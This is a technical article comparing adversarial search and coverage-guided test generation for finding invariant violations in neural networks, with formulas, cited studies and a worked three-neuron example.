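# Finding invariant violations in machine-learning models: adversarial search compared with coverage-driven test generation

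## What an invariant is and how a test shows it broken

An invariant of a machine-learning model is a rule that the model's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated set. For example, a bank may want to ensure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score, and the makers of a camera system may want to ensure that a barely visible change to a picture never changes its label. Measuring accuracy doesn't show whether such a rule holds, because accuracy is an average over a sample. A model can label 99% of a sample correctly and still break the rule on inputs outside the sample. Testers therefore search for violations, which are allowed inputs (or pairs of related inputs) on which the rule fails.

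Testers look for violations in two main ways. In adversarial search, which was developed largely by people studying attacks on image classifiers, a program picks each new test input to come closer to breaking the invariant. Coverage-driven generation comes from software engineering, where testers have long tried to run every line of a program at least once. For a neural network, it means producing inputs that exercise as many of the network's internal states as possible. Both methods find violations, but it is much less obvious which finds more for the same effort, or how confident a tester can be in the model when neither finds any. The answers depend on what counts as a violation.

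### Models, neurons and gradients

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x (the pixels of an image, a row of a table, a piece of text) and returns an output f(x). The function depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training program has adjusted to fit examples. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that such models generally come with examples of the intended behaviour but no well-defined specification. Someone testing an image classifier, for example, has labelled photographs but nothing like the tax rules against which payroll software can be checked, so they have to write any rule beyond classifying those photographs correctly.

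A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer yields one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the output. (Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities.)

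A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is. For example, it might grow as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. The gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, gives the direction of these changes. We can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to an input image, which gives one number per pixel for how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens.

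### From a sentence to a test

The simplest invariants constrain one output at a time, requiring a condition R(x, f(x)) to hold for every x in the allowed set S. Others compare two outputs, requiring a condition R(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) to hold for every related pair (x, x′) in S. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, 2022) extends this to k runs of a model, using the term "k-safety properties" from formal methods. In one of its examples, a credit model that refuses an applicant should also refuse the same applicant with a lower income, so showing a violation requires comparing two runs.

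*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's correctness as the probability that its label for a future input matches the true one. Unlike accuracy, an invariant must hold for every case in the allowed set. A single violation therefore refutes it, while passing tests, however many, prove it only if they cover the whole set.

To turn an English sentence into something a computer can test, a tester has to choose the allowed set, the relation, the oracle and the violation score.

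The allowed set is the easiest to neglect. Dola and colleagues note that an ordinary program typically validates its input and returns an error if the input is invalid, while a network usually has no error output. A digit classifier, for example, will label a picture of static as one of the ten digits. If the allowed set isn't stated, a search can end up at inputs like that, where a "violation" is little evidence of how the model behaves in use.

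The relation is the condition the outputs must meet, such as being equal, in a certain order, or within some tolerance of each other. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a test shows a violation. In principle it only checks the relation, but in practice it is software (or a person) with its own settings, which can affect the result more than the model does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a language model's replies to school mathematics problems. The model's reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, even though its replies were the same. The gap is large, though this was a small exploratory check on one model and one task.

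An oracle that returns only pass or fail gives a search little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a test that nearly broke the rule from one that came nowhere near. The search can instead use a violation score, a number v that is higher the closer a test comes to breaking the rule. It is convenient to set the threshold at zero, so that v is negative when the rule holds and positive when it fails.

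### Five invariants written out

One invariant is that small changes to an image keep its label. For a photograph x, the allowed images are every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images and ε is the largest distance permitted. Testers measure distance as the biggest change to any one pixel (L∞), the straight-line distance (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0). The choice matters because turning a single pixel from black to white is a minimal change by L0 and the greatest possible by L∞. The relation is f(x′) = f(x), so the oracle measures the distance and compares the two labels. The score v is the model's highest score for any other label minus its score for the original one. If the model gives 4.1 to the original label, "cat", and 3.8 to "dog", the next highest, v is −0.3, and the search must raise v by 0.3 to bring the two labels level.

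Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) call this local robustness in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, because it concerns the inputs around one chosen x. It can't hold around every x unless the model gives every input the same label. If a classifier uses two labels on a continuous range of inputs, there is a boundary between them, and points just either side of it get different labels however small ε is. Their global version therefore sets a weaker requirement, that the outputs for two close inputs differ by no more than a set amount. Testers mostly use the local rule and claim that it holds around each of a list of seeds, which are ordinary inputs, such as test-set photographs, from which a test generator starts.

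For the loan decision, the allowed set consists of pairs of applications that are identical except in a protected attribute such as sex or race. Both must get the same decision, so the oracle only has to compare the two decisions. Suppose the model approves a loan when its estimated probability of repayment reaches 0.5, and let p and p′ be its estimates for the two applications. A good score is the smaller of max(p, p′) − 0.5 and 0.5 − min(p, p′), which is positive only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities. The difference between p and p′ is a worse score, because 0.95 and 0.70 are far apart but both mean approval, while 0.51 and 0.49 are close together but violate the invariant. The protected attribute has few values to try, so the search varies the rest of the application, identically in both copies.

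This rule is narrow. A model that ignores the sex field but infers sex from first names will pass every such test, as long as the first name doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues found many definitions of fairness in the literature and no firm consensus on any of them. Identical treatment of near-identical applicants is one that is easy to test.

The requirement that a credit score never fall when income rises is also a rule about pairs. In the allowed pairs, x′ has a higher income than x and every other feature is the same. The relation is f(x) ≤ f(x′), a property that *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) calls individual monotonicity. The oracle computes the violation score, v = f(x) − f(x′), which is the number of points the applicant loses by earning more. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) separates this "weak" version from a "strong" one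 in which the other features may differ in any way. Both versions have the same English wording and the same relation, but they allow different pairs. Under the strong version, an applicant with several defaults must score at least as well as one with none who earns slightly less, which hardly any lender would want.

Compression shrinks a model, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, so that it can run on a phone. The invariant here is that the original model f and its compressed copy g must give the same label to every allowed input. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for disagreements that is guided by the gap between the two models' top probabilities. While the labels still agree, the search treats a wider gap as closer to a violation. When the gaps for two inputs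 are nearly equal, it prefers an input that produces a pair of outputs unlike any seen before. One of the models tested was LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. LeNet-5 and its 8-bit copy had the same accuracy, 98.81%, but disagreed on 5 of 10,000 test images. By adding noise, blurring and changing pixels, the search found a disagreement from each of 500 seeds, after an average of 117 queries to the pair of models.

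The allowed set again determines how much these disagreements should worry a developer. Tian and colleagues kept pixel values in their legal range, but their algorithm doesn't limit how far an image can drift from its seed, so some of the disagreements may occur on images that no user would send.

Their experiments also show how much the search's success depends on the score. DiffChaser, an earlier tool, altered images in the same ways but ranked them by how uncertain either model was on its own. On three large photograph classifiers, it succeeded from 12% to 21% of seeds, while the newer search succeeded from all of them. Tian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the score, though the two tools also differ in how they search. In a preliminary check, the group tested images that two standard attacks had crafted to fool the original model alone. On average, only 18.6 in 10,000 made the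 original and the copy disagree, so images that violate the small-change rule seem mostly not to violate the agreement rule.

Those were small image models, but researchers have since found language models that also behave differently despite having the same accuracy. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of published results, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one benchmark. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

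The last invariant is a rule of conduct for a language model, for example that a shop's assistant never discloses one customer's address to another. It constrains a single output. The allowed set might be every message up to a certain length that a customer could type, with the shop's own instructions to the model held fixed. Here f(x) may not have a single value, because identical prompts can lead to different replies, sometimes even at settings meant to remove the randomness, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. The tester therefore has to decide whether one bad reply in a thousand breaks the rule, which it presumably does if the rule contains the word "never".

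Software can search a reply for a known address, but a rule such as "gives no medical advice" needs a grader as its oracle, either a person or a second language model that reads the reply next to the rule. Graders are not always consistent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) cites a study by Yagubyan in which repeated judgments of which of two replies was better flipped on 13.6% of trials on average. To get a violation score, the tester can have the grader rate each reply from 0 to 10 and subtract from that rating the threshold at which a reply counts as a breach. A reply that names the customer's street then scores higher than a flat refusal, so the search can build on the higher-scoring reply.

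### Oracles without labels

Of the oracles in these five examples, only the grader judges each output separately. The others compare outputs with each other, so they can be used without knowing the right answer. Software testers developed this approach long before neural networks were common, for programs whose output is too hard to check, a difficulty they call the oracle problem.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new tests from tests that a program had already passed. For example, suppose a program computes the shortest route from x to y through a large road network. Checking that the route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from y to x must be the same, so the tester can run the query in reverse, and the program has a bug if the two distances differ. This relation doesn't hold with one-way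 streets, so the allowed set must exclude them. A sine function can be checked the same way, because sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal, whatever their value is.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs when the right answer is unknown. Zheng and colleagues, who reviewed 93 studies that combine it with language models, describe four phases: generating source inputs, transforming them into follow-up inputs, running the system on all of them, and checking the relation. In their example, a film-review classifier should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

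The method is only as good as the relation it tests. Replacing "good" with "fine" could reasonably change a review's label from positive to neutral, so a tester who allows that swap will collect false alarms. Satisfying the relation is also necessary but far from sufficient for correct behaviour, since a model that labels both the original and the edited review negative passes the test even though neither is negative.

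Differential testing gives several systems the same input and looks for disagreement. Disagreement is the strongest evidence of a defect in conventional programs, because if two implementations of one algorithm return different results, at least one is faulty. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Alebiosu and others that found 16 faults this way across 7 implementations of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Disagreement between two separately trained networks is weaker evidence, since they may disagree over a blurry picture that has no clear answer. Comparing them also won't expose a mistake that both learned from the same data. A compressed copy is easier to test because the original serves as the reference, and any departure from it counts as a violation. Other uses of differential testing listed in *DiffGAN* (2024) are choosing between candidate models, catching changes from one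 version of a model to the next, and detecting that a supposedly new model derives from an existing one.

### A network to work through by hand

A very small network is enough to show how the pieces fit. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is a score, s = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3 − 0.3. The model assigns class A if s is greater than 0 and class B otherwise. Roughly, h1 and h2 compare the two inputs, and h3 is positive only when the inputs sum to more than 1.

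The invariant is that moving each input by at most 0.1 does not change the class. Three seeds will serve as starting points.

| Seed | (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | A |
| b | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.5 | B |
| c | (0.65, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | A |

The allowed set around each seed is a square that extends 0.1 in every direction. The oracle checks that the new point lies in the square and compares its class with the seed's. The violation score, computed at the new point, is −s for a seed in class A and s for a seed in class B. Before any search, the scores are −1.1 for a, −1.5 for b and −0.15 for c.

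We now test two points near c. Raising both inputs by 0.1 gives (0.75, 0.6), where s is 0.35. The class is still A, so the test passes, and the violation score has dropped to −0.35, which is further from a violation than the seed was. Lowering x1 alone by 0.1 gives (0.55, 0.5), where h1 and h3 are both 0.05, so s = 0.1 + 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.15 and the class is B. The invariant is broken at c because c and (0.55, 0.5) get different classes.

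### Steering and spreading

Adversarial search would start at a seed, try a change, and use the violation score to choose what to try next. From c, lowering x1 to 0.62 brings s down from 0.15 to 0.06. The class hasn't changed, but the score has improved, so the search keeps the change and lowers x1 further. If the weights are available, the search can use a gradient to choose the direction. Otherwise, it can try random changes and keep the ones that improve the score, as Tian and colleagues did with their compressed models. Either way, the score that guides each step is specific to the invariant, so a search for violations of a different invariant would need a different score.

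Coverage-driven generation instead spreads its tests across the network's internal states. A coverage criterion divides these states into units and counts how many the tests have exercised. In the simplest case, each unit is a neuron, and a test exercises it by pushing its activation above a threshold. Seed a makes h1 and h3 positive and leaves h2 at zero, so a generator that started there would keep any new input with x2 greater than x1, because it would activate h2. The generator alters the inputs it keeps to make more, and passes each one to the oracle. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. In the pure form of the method, the invariant is used only by the oracle and doesn't influence which inputs are chosen. Many tools are hybrids, though. DeepXplore, one of those that Dola and colleagues examined, generates inputs to increase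 both neuron coverage and disagreement between several models.

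## Generating tests that cover a network's internal states

Programmers measure code coverage to see how much of a program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of instructions run by at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of if-statement outcomes taken by at least one test, counting "yes" and "no" separately. High coverage doesn't show that a program is correct, but gaps show where mistakes could go unnoticed, so some safety standards set a minimum. For example, the space-industry standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, *DeepGauge*, 2018).

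Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies matrices, and Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that it often executes the same lines and takes the same branches for different inputs. A single photograph may cover nearly all of the code. The activations do change from one input to the next, so researchers count activated neurons instead of executed lines.

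A neuron that no test activates is like a line of code that no test runs, in that an error there can go unnoticed. The score in the example network is s = 2·h1 − 2·h2 + h3 − 0.3. Suppose the −2 were mistakenly +2. Seeds a and c leave h2 at zero, so their scores would stay the same. Seed b activates h2, so its score would rise from −1.5 to 0.9 and its class would change. The analogy is limited, though, because a trained network usually has no single wrong weight to find. Its label depends on all the activations together, and the label can be wrong even when every neuron has been active in many earlier tests.

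### Criteria that count neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017, along with a tool named DeepXplore. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of tests, φ(x, n) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold. Then

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. The word "some" matters. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) print the formula in *CAGFuzz* with "for all" instead, which would count only the neurons that every test activates. For seeds a and b at threshold 0, that version gives 0%, while the intended one gives 100%.

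The tester chooses the threshold, and this choice can change how many neurons count as covered. Seed a produces activations of 0.6, 0 and 0.2, and seed b produces 0, 0.6 and 0. Together they cover all three neurons at threshold 0, two of the three at 0.5, and none at 0.7.

Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria, which start from the range of activations that each neuron shows on the training data, from low(n) to high(n). For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

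KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage concern activations outside the training range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and L the set that some test pushes below low(n), then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = |U| / |N|

Top-k coverage compares each neuron with the others in its layer. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

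TKNC(T, k) = |{n ∈ N : n is in its layer's top k for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

The table gives these figures for the example network's hidden neurons, assuming that each neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The last column adds a third test at (0.9, 0.9), where h1 and h2 are zero and h3 is 0.8.

| Criterion | Seeds a and b | With (0.9, 0.9) added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
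| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2-multisection | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Top-1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Boundary | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Strong activation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last two rows stay at zero because no legal input pushes an activation outside the range from 0 to 1. Real networks also have coverage units that no test can reach. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, z) and was inactive on some training input has a lower bound of 0, and no test can push it below that. A tester who sees a boundary coverage of 9% therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 91% tests could cover.

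Ma and colleagues measured coverage on LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons. The 10,000 standard test images reached 9.1% of its boundary units, 70.4% of its sections with 1,000 sections per neuron, and 39.7% with 10,000 per neuron. They then added 10,000 images that an attack had altered to make the network misclassify them. Boundary coverage rose to 16.2%, and 10,000-section coverage rose to 52.3%. They take such rises as a sign that higher coverage may come with a better chance of finding defects.

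This is weak evidence, because the enlarged set had twice as many images and adding tests can't lower any of these figures. The finest criterion depends heavily on the number of tests, because each test reaches at most one section per neuron. The group also ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, with 10,000 sections per neuron. The photographs covered 22.8% of the sections, when the most they could have covered was 50%.

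Surprise coverage, a later criterion, depends on how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average measured in units of the data's own spread. For a list of activations a, a training average μ and a covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each pair of neurons varies together), it is

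d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

A score of this kind, known as surprise adequacy, has no upper limit. To turn these scores into a percentage, the tester sets a lower and an upper bound and divides the range between them into buckets. Surprise coverage is the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test's score.

### Pairs of tests that isolate one cause

Aviation software has to meet a stricter criterion than branch coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for which four tests are enough:

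| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Across tests 1 and 2, each condition and the decision already take both values. But all three conditions change between those tests, so they don't show which one affected the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes. It also changes between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in whether b = 0, and between tests 1 and 4, which differ only in whether c ≠ 4.

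Sun and colleagues carry this over to networks by treating a neuron j as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Two inputs cover the pair (i, j) in one of four ways:

- Sign-sign: neuron i switches between active and inactive, no other neuron in its layer switches, and j switches.
- Value-sign: no neuron in i's layer switches, but i's value changes a lot, and j switches.
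- Sign-value: i alone switches in its layer, and j's value changes a lot without switching.
- Value-value: neither layer's neuron switches, but both values change a lot.

The tester decides what counts as "a lot", for example a doubling. For each of the four, coverage is the share of pairs (i, j) that at least one pair of tests in the set covers.

If we take the final score s as the decision, the violation at seed c is a value-sign pair. Moving from (0.65, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.5) reduces h1 and h3 from 0.15 to 0.05 and changes the sign of s, but doesn't switch any hidden neuron on or off. Two inputs at opposite ends of the input range could also satisfy the criterion, so the generator has to keep the pair close.

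Sun and colleagues' generator does this by linear programming. An input fixes which neurons are active, which reduces a network of max(0, z) neurons to linear equations. A standard solver can then look for the nearest input that meets the required conditions. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Sun and colleagues (2018) tried the generator on ten small digit classifiers. It reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the generated pairs were close together but had different labels. Minimising the distance between paired inputs probably contributed to the second result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage criterion.

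### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task, and uses disagreement between them as the oracle. It alters an input by following the gradient of an objective with two parts, which in outline is

J(x) = D(x) + λ · φ(x, n)

Here D(x) grows as one network's output departs from the others', n is a neuron that no test has activated yet, and λ sets how much coverage counts relative to disagreement. The search goes as follows:

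1. Take a seed on which the networks agree, and choose an uncovered neuron n.
2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the input.
3. Change the input slightly in that direction, using only a permitted kind of change, such as making the whole image brighter.
4. Run all the networks. If their labels differ, store the input and update the coverage. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a set number of times.

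The coverage term sometimes gives the search no direction. At seed a in the example network, h2 is zero and stays zero under any small change to the input, so its gradient is zero. To make progress, a program would have to raise x2 − x1, the sum inside the max.

D(x) measures how strongly an input violates the rule that the networks agree. With λ set to zero, the procedure would be an ordinary adversarial search, so the disagreements that DeepXplore finds aren't necessarily due to coverage.

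Its oracle has weaknesses too. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran the published code and found that the oracle wrongly passed some inputs because all the networks made similar predictions, and flagged others that were correct. The oracle also needs several accurate networks for the same task.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer keep the altered inputs that reach new code and alter them again, a method that has exposed many serious bugs in ordinary software. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter apply the same loop to networks:

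1. Pick an input from a pool, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for example by adding noise.
3. Run the network and record its activations and output.
4. If the activations count as new coverage, add the mutated input to the pool.
5. Pass the output to the oracle. If the invariant fails, save the input as a violation.

Every mutated input goes to the oracle, including those that add no coverage. Coverage only decides which inputs the fuzzer builds on.

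TensorFuzz favours recent additions to its pool when it chooses the next input to mutate. The probability of choosing an input is proportional to e raised to the time it was added, so an input added one unit of time later is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. TensorFuzz mutates images by adding random noise, and the user can limit how far any pixel moves from its value in the original seed. It mutates text by deleting, inserting or replacing one random character.

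Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as their coverage measure because a few inputs can reach full coverage. Their program instead stores lists of activations, often only those of the last layer or the one before it. An input adds coverage if its list is further than a distance L from the nearest stored list. If L is too small, almost every input counts as new and the criterion doesn't help guide the search.

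This rule can keep useful inputs that neuron coverage would drop. Once seeds a and b are in the pool, seed c activates no new neuron. But its hidden activations lie about 0.45 from those of a and further from those of b, so with L = 0.3 the fuzzer would keep it. Lowering x1 by 0.1 from its value in c changes the class.

DeepHunter, which can work with several coverage criteria, differs in how it picks and mutates inputs. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for FeedForward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe it as a general-purpose tool that adapts its heuristics to feedback from each run. *DeepHunter* (2019) reports that choosing diverse inputs did more for coverage and for finding defects than TensorFuzz's rule of choosing recent ones. It also reports that DeepHunter found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz in a compressed copy of MobileNet, an image classifier for phones,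 when criteria based on boundary regions guided the search.

Every fuzzer of this kind must limit mutation, or the images turn into noise. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) allows pixels to take any legal value if only a small share of them change. If more change, no pixel may move by more than a set fraction of the full range. CAGFuzz instead uses a second network to extract features from the original and mutated images, and keeps the mutated image only if the features are similar enough.

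### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow first tested the rule that a network's calculations always produce finite numbers. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless loss formula, so that some inputs might produce "not a number", the result of undefined operations such as zero divided by zero. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault. The fuzzer triggered it in all ten runs, while random search did not trigger it in any of ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

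They also argue that a gradient search might not help here, because no ordinary number is closer to "not a number" than any other. That is true of the final value, but a tester who suspected an overflow could use the size of the intermediate numbers as a violation score.

In the second experiment, on compression, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched around individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found a disagreement for 70% of these starting images. It measured coverage only on the 32-bit model, so differences between the two models did not guide the search. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreement.

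In a third test, the fuzzer and random search each spent 24 hours looking for openings that would make a small language model trained on Shakespeare repeat itself or produce forbidden words. Both made the model repeat itself, but the fuzzer made it produce six of the ten forbidden words and random search only one. Each method was run only once, so some of this difference could be luck.

The fuzzer did better than random search, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from coverage. A fuzzer mutates inputs that it has already mutated, so changes accumulate. Odena and Goodfellow report no control that chose at random which mutated inputs to keep, which would have separated the effect of accumulation from that of coverage. All three models were tiy even by the standards of 2018. A later version of *TensorFuzz* by Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) combines the method with property-based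 testing, in which the tester states a property that outputs must have and a program looks for inputs that break it.

### Full coverage without a violation

In the example network, seeds a and b alone bring neuron coverage to 100% at threshold 0. Within the 0.1 that the invariant allows, the lowest score around seed a comes from lowering x1 to 0.8 and raising x2 to 0.4:

s = 2 · 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7

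This score is still positive, so every allowed change leaves seed a in class A. Around seed b, the highest score comes from raising x1 to 0.3 and lowering x2 to 0.7, which gives −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1. This is negative, so every allowed change leaves b in class B. Coverage is complete, and there is no violation near either seed, although there is one near c.

Adding (0.9, 0.9) satisfies every criterion in the table that the network can satisfy, but it doesn't reveal a violation, because the lowest score in the allowed square around that point is 0.1. The class changes where s crosses zero. Near c, h1 and h3 are active on both sides of that crossing, just as they are at seed a, so a criterion based only on which neurons are active can't distinguish the two sides.

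### Criteria that fill up and criteria that cost too much

Neuron coverage also approaches 100% with few inputs on real networks. Sun and colleagues found that 25 randomly chosen digit images were enough to bring it close to 100%. On LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% with two inputs and continued to find inputs that made networks disagree long afterward. They explain this by saying that most inputs activate every neuron. This seems inconsistent with another of their results, in which ten random inputs gave an average coverage of only 30.5% across LeNet-1 and two larger related networks. The two inputs that reached 100% were unusual ones on which the networks disagreed, so the result shows how small a test set with full coverage can be, rather than the coverage to expect from two ordinary images.

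A finer criterion is harder to satisfy fully but takes more computation. Sekhon and Fleming proposed checking the combinations of active and inactive states within triplets of neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. Triplet coverage was 8.9% for ten random inputs and 31% for 550 generated ones, whose neuron coverage was 98.5%. LeNet-5 has only 268 neurons but 651,720 triplets, and updating its triplet coverage took about two seconds on average. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each would have about 500 million triplets.

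Safety coverage is stricter and requires a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons in the whole network. A hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Sun and colleagues call this criterion computationally intractable. Their own criteria take less computation, but the linear-programming generator suits only small and medium-sized networks, so they use a gradient search for large ones. That search is not guaranteed to find a suitable pair when one exists.

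In the example network, even this most demanding criterion fails to expose the violation. The three hidden neurons can produce only six combinations of active and inactive states, because h1 and h2 are never active together. The tests (0.9, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0) produce all six, and none of these tests changes class when its inputs move by up to 0.1.

### Coverage without thresholds

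Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid thresholds. Kim and colleagues set out the reasons. Activations are continuous, and a threshold splits them artificially. With a threshold of 0.5, activations of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different, while 0.51 and 50 count as the same. Most earlier criteria also treat neurons as independent, although neurons in a layer process an input jointly and their outputs are correlated. Testers also had to choose thresholds and numbers of sections by hand. Yuan and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no such settings and that graphics processors could compute quickly and update as tests arrived.

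NLC measures how widely the activations spread. For a layer l with m neurons, it averages the absolute values of all the entries in the covariance matrix:

NLC(l) = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Here cov(i, j) is the product of neuron i's and neuron j's deviations from their respective means, averaged over all tests. When i and j are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLC values.

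Kim and colleagues object that this measure isn't a coverage criterion, because it can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

The same thing happens in the example network, where the NLC of the hidden layer is 0.054 for seeds a and b. Adding seed c lowers it to 0.037, even though c is the only one of the three with a violation nearby.

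Yuan and colleagues partly foresaw this, so they update the value only when a test raises it and otherwise ignore the test. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding the tests at ±10 raises it to 62.5. If the tests at ±10 come first, the variance is 100, and the program ignores the tests at ±5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the same test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Shuffling could therefore reverse the ranking of two test sets whose values differ by a few per cent. In every case, more than 89% of the total NLC came from the last layer.

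NLC has no maximum either, so a tester has no target and no stopping point. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the activations fill, but concede that the basic problems would remain.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good criterion should rank ordinary test images above images with small adversarial changes that leave the label intact, and only NLC did so. To check this assumption, Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. This difference is too small to show that altered images expose more faults, but it does not support the assumption that they expose fewer. Kim and colleagues accept that a test generator could still aim to increase NLC, and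 they do not object to the design of the experiments in which Yuan and colleagues used it that way.

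## Searching for violations with gradients

If the tester has the network's weights, an adversarial search can follow ∇v, the gradient of the violation score v with respect to the input. Raising an input value whose gradient entry is positive, or lowering one whose entry is negative, brings the input closer to a violation. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole gradient, even for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, whereas testing each value separately would take 150,000 runs.

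### One step from seed c

At seed c, (0.65, 0.5), the neurons h1 and h3 are active and h2 is not, so the score of the example network simplifies to

s = 2(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.3 = 3·x1 − x2 − 1.3

The gradient of s is therefore (3, −1). Seed c is in class A, so s must fall to produce a violation, and the search moves against the gradient's signs by lowering x1 and raising x2. If each input may move by 0.1, the step ends at (0.55, 0.60). There h1 is 0, h2 is 0.05 and h3 is 0.15, so s = −0.1 + 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.25 and the class is B. In the earlier test, lowering x1 alone reduced s only to −0.15.

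The slope for x2 is a third of the slope for x1, but the step moves both by the full 0.1. The limit applies to each input separately, so moving x2 less would not allow x1 to move more.

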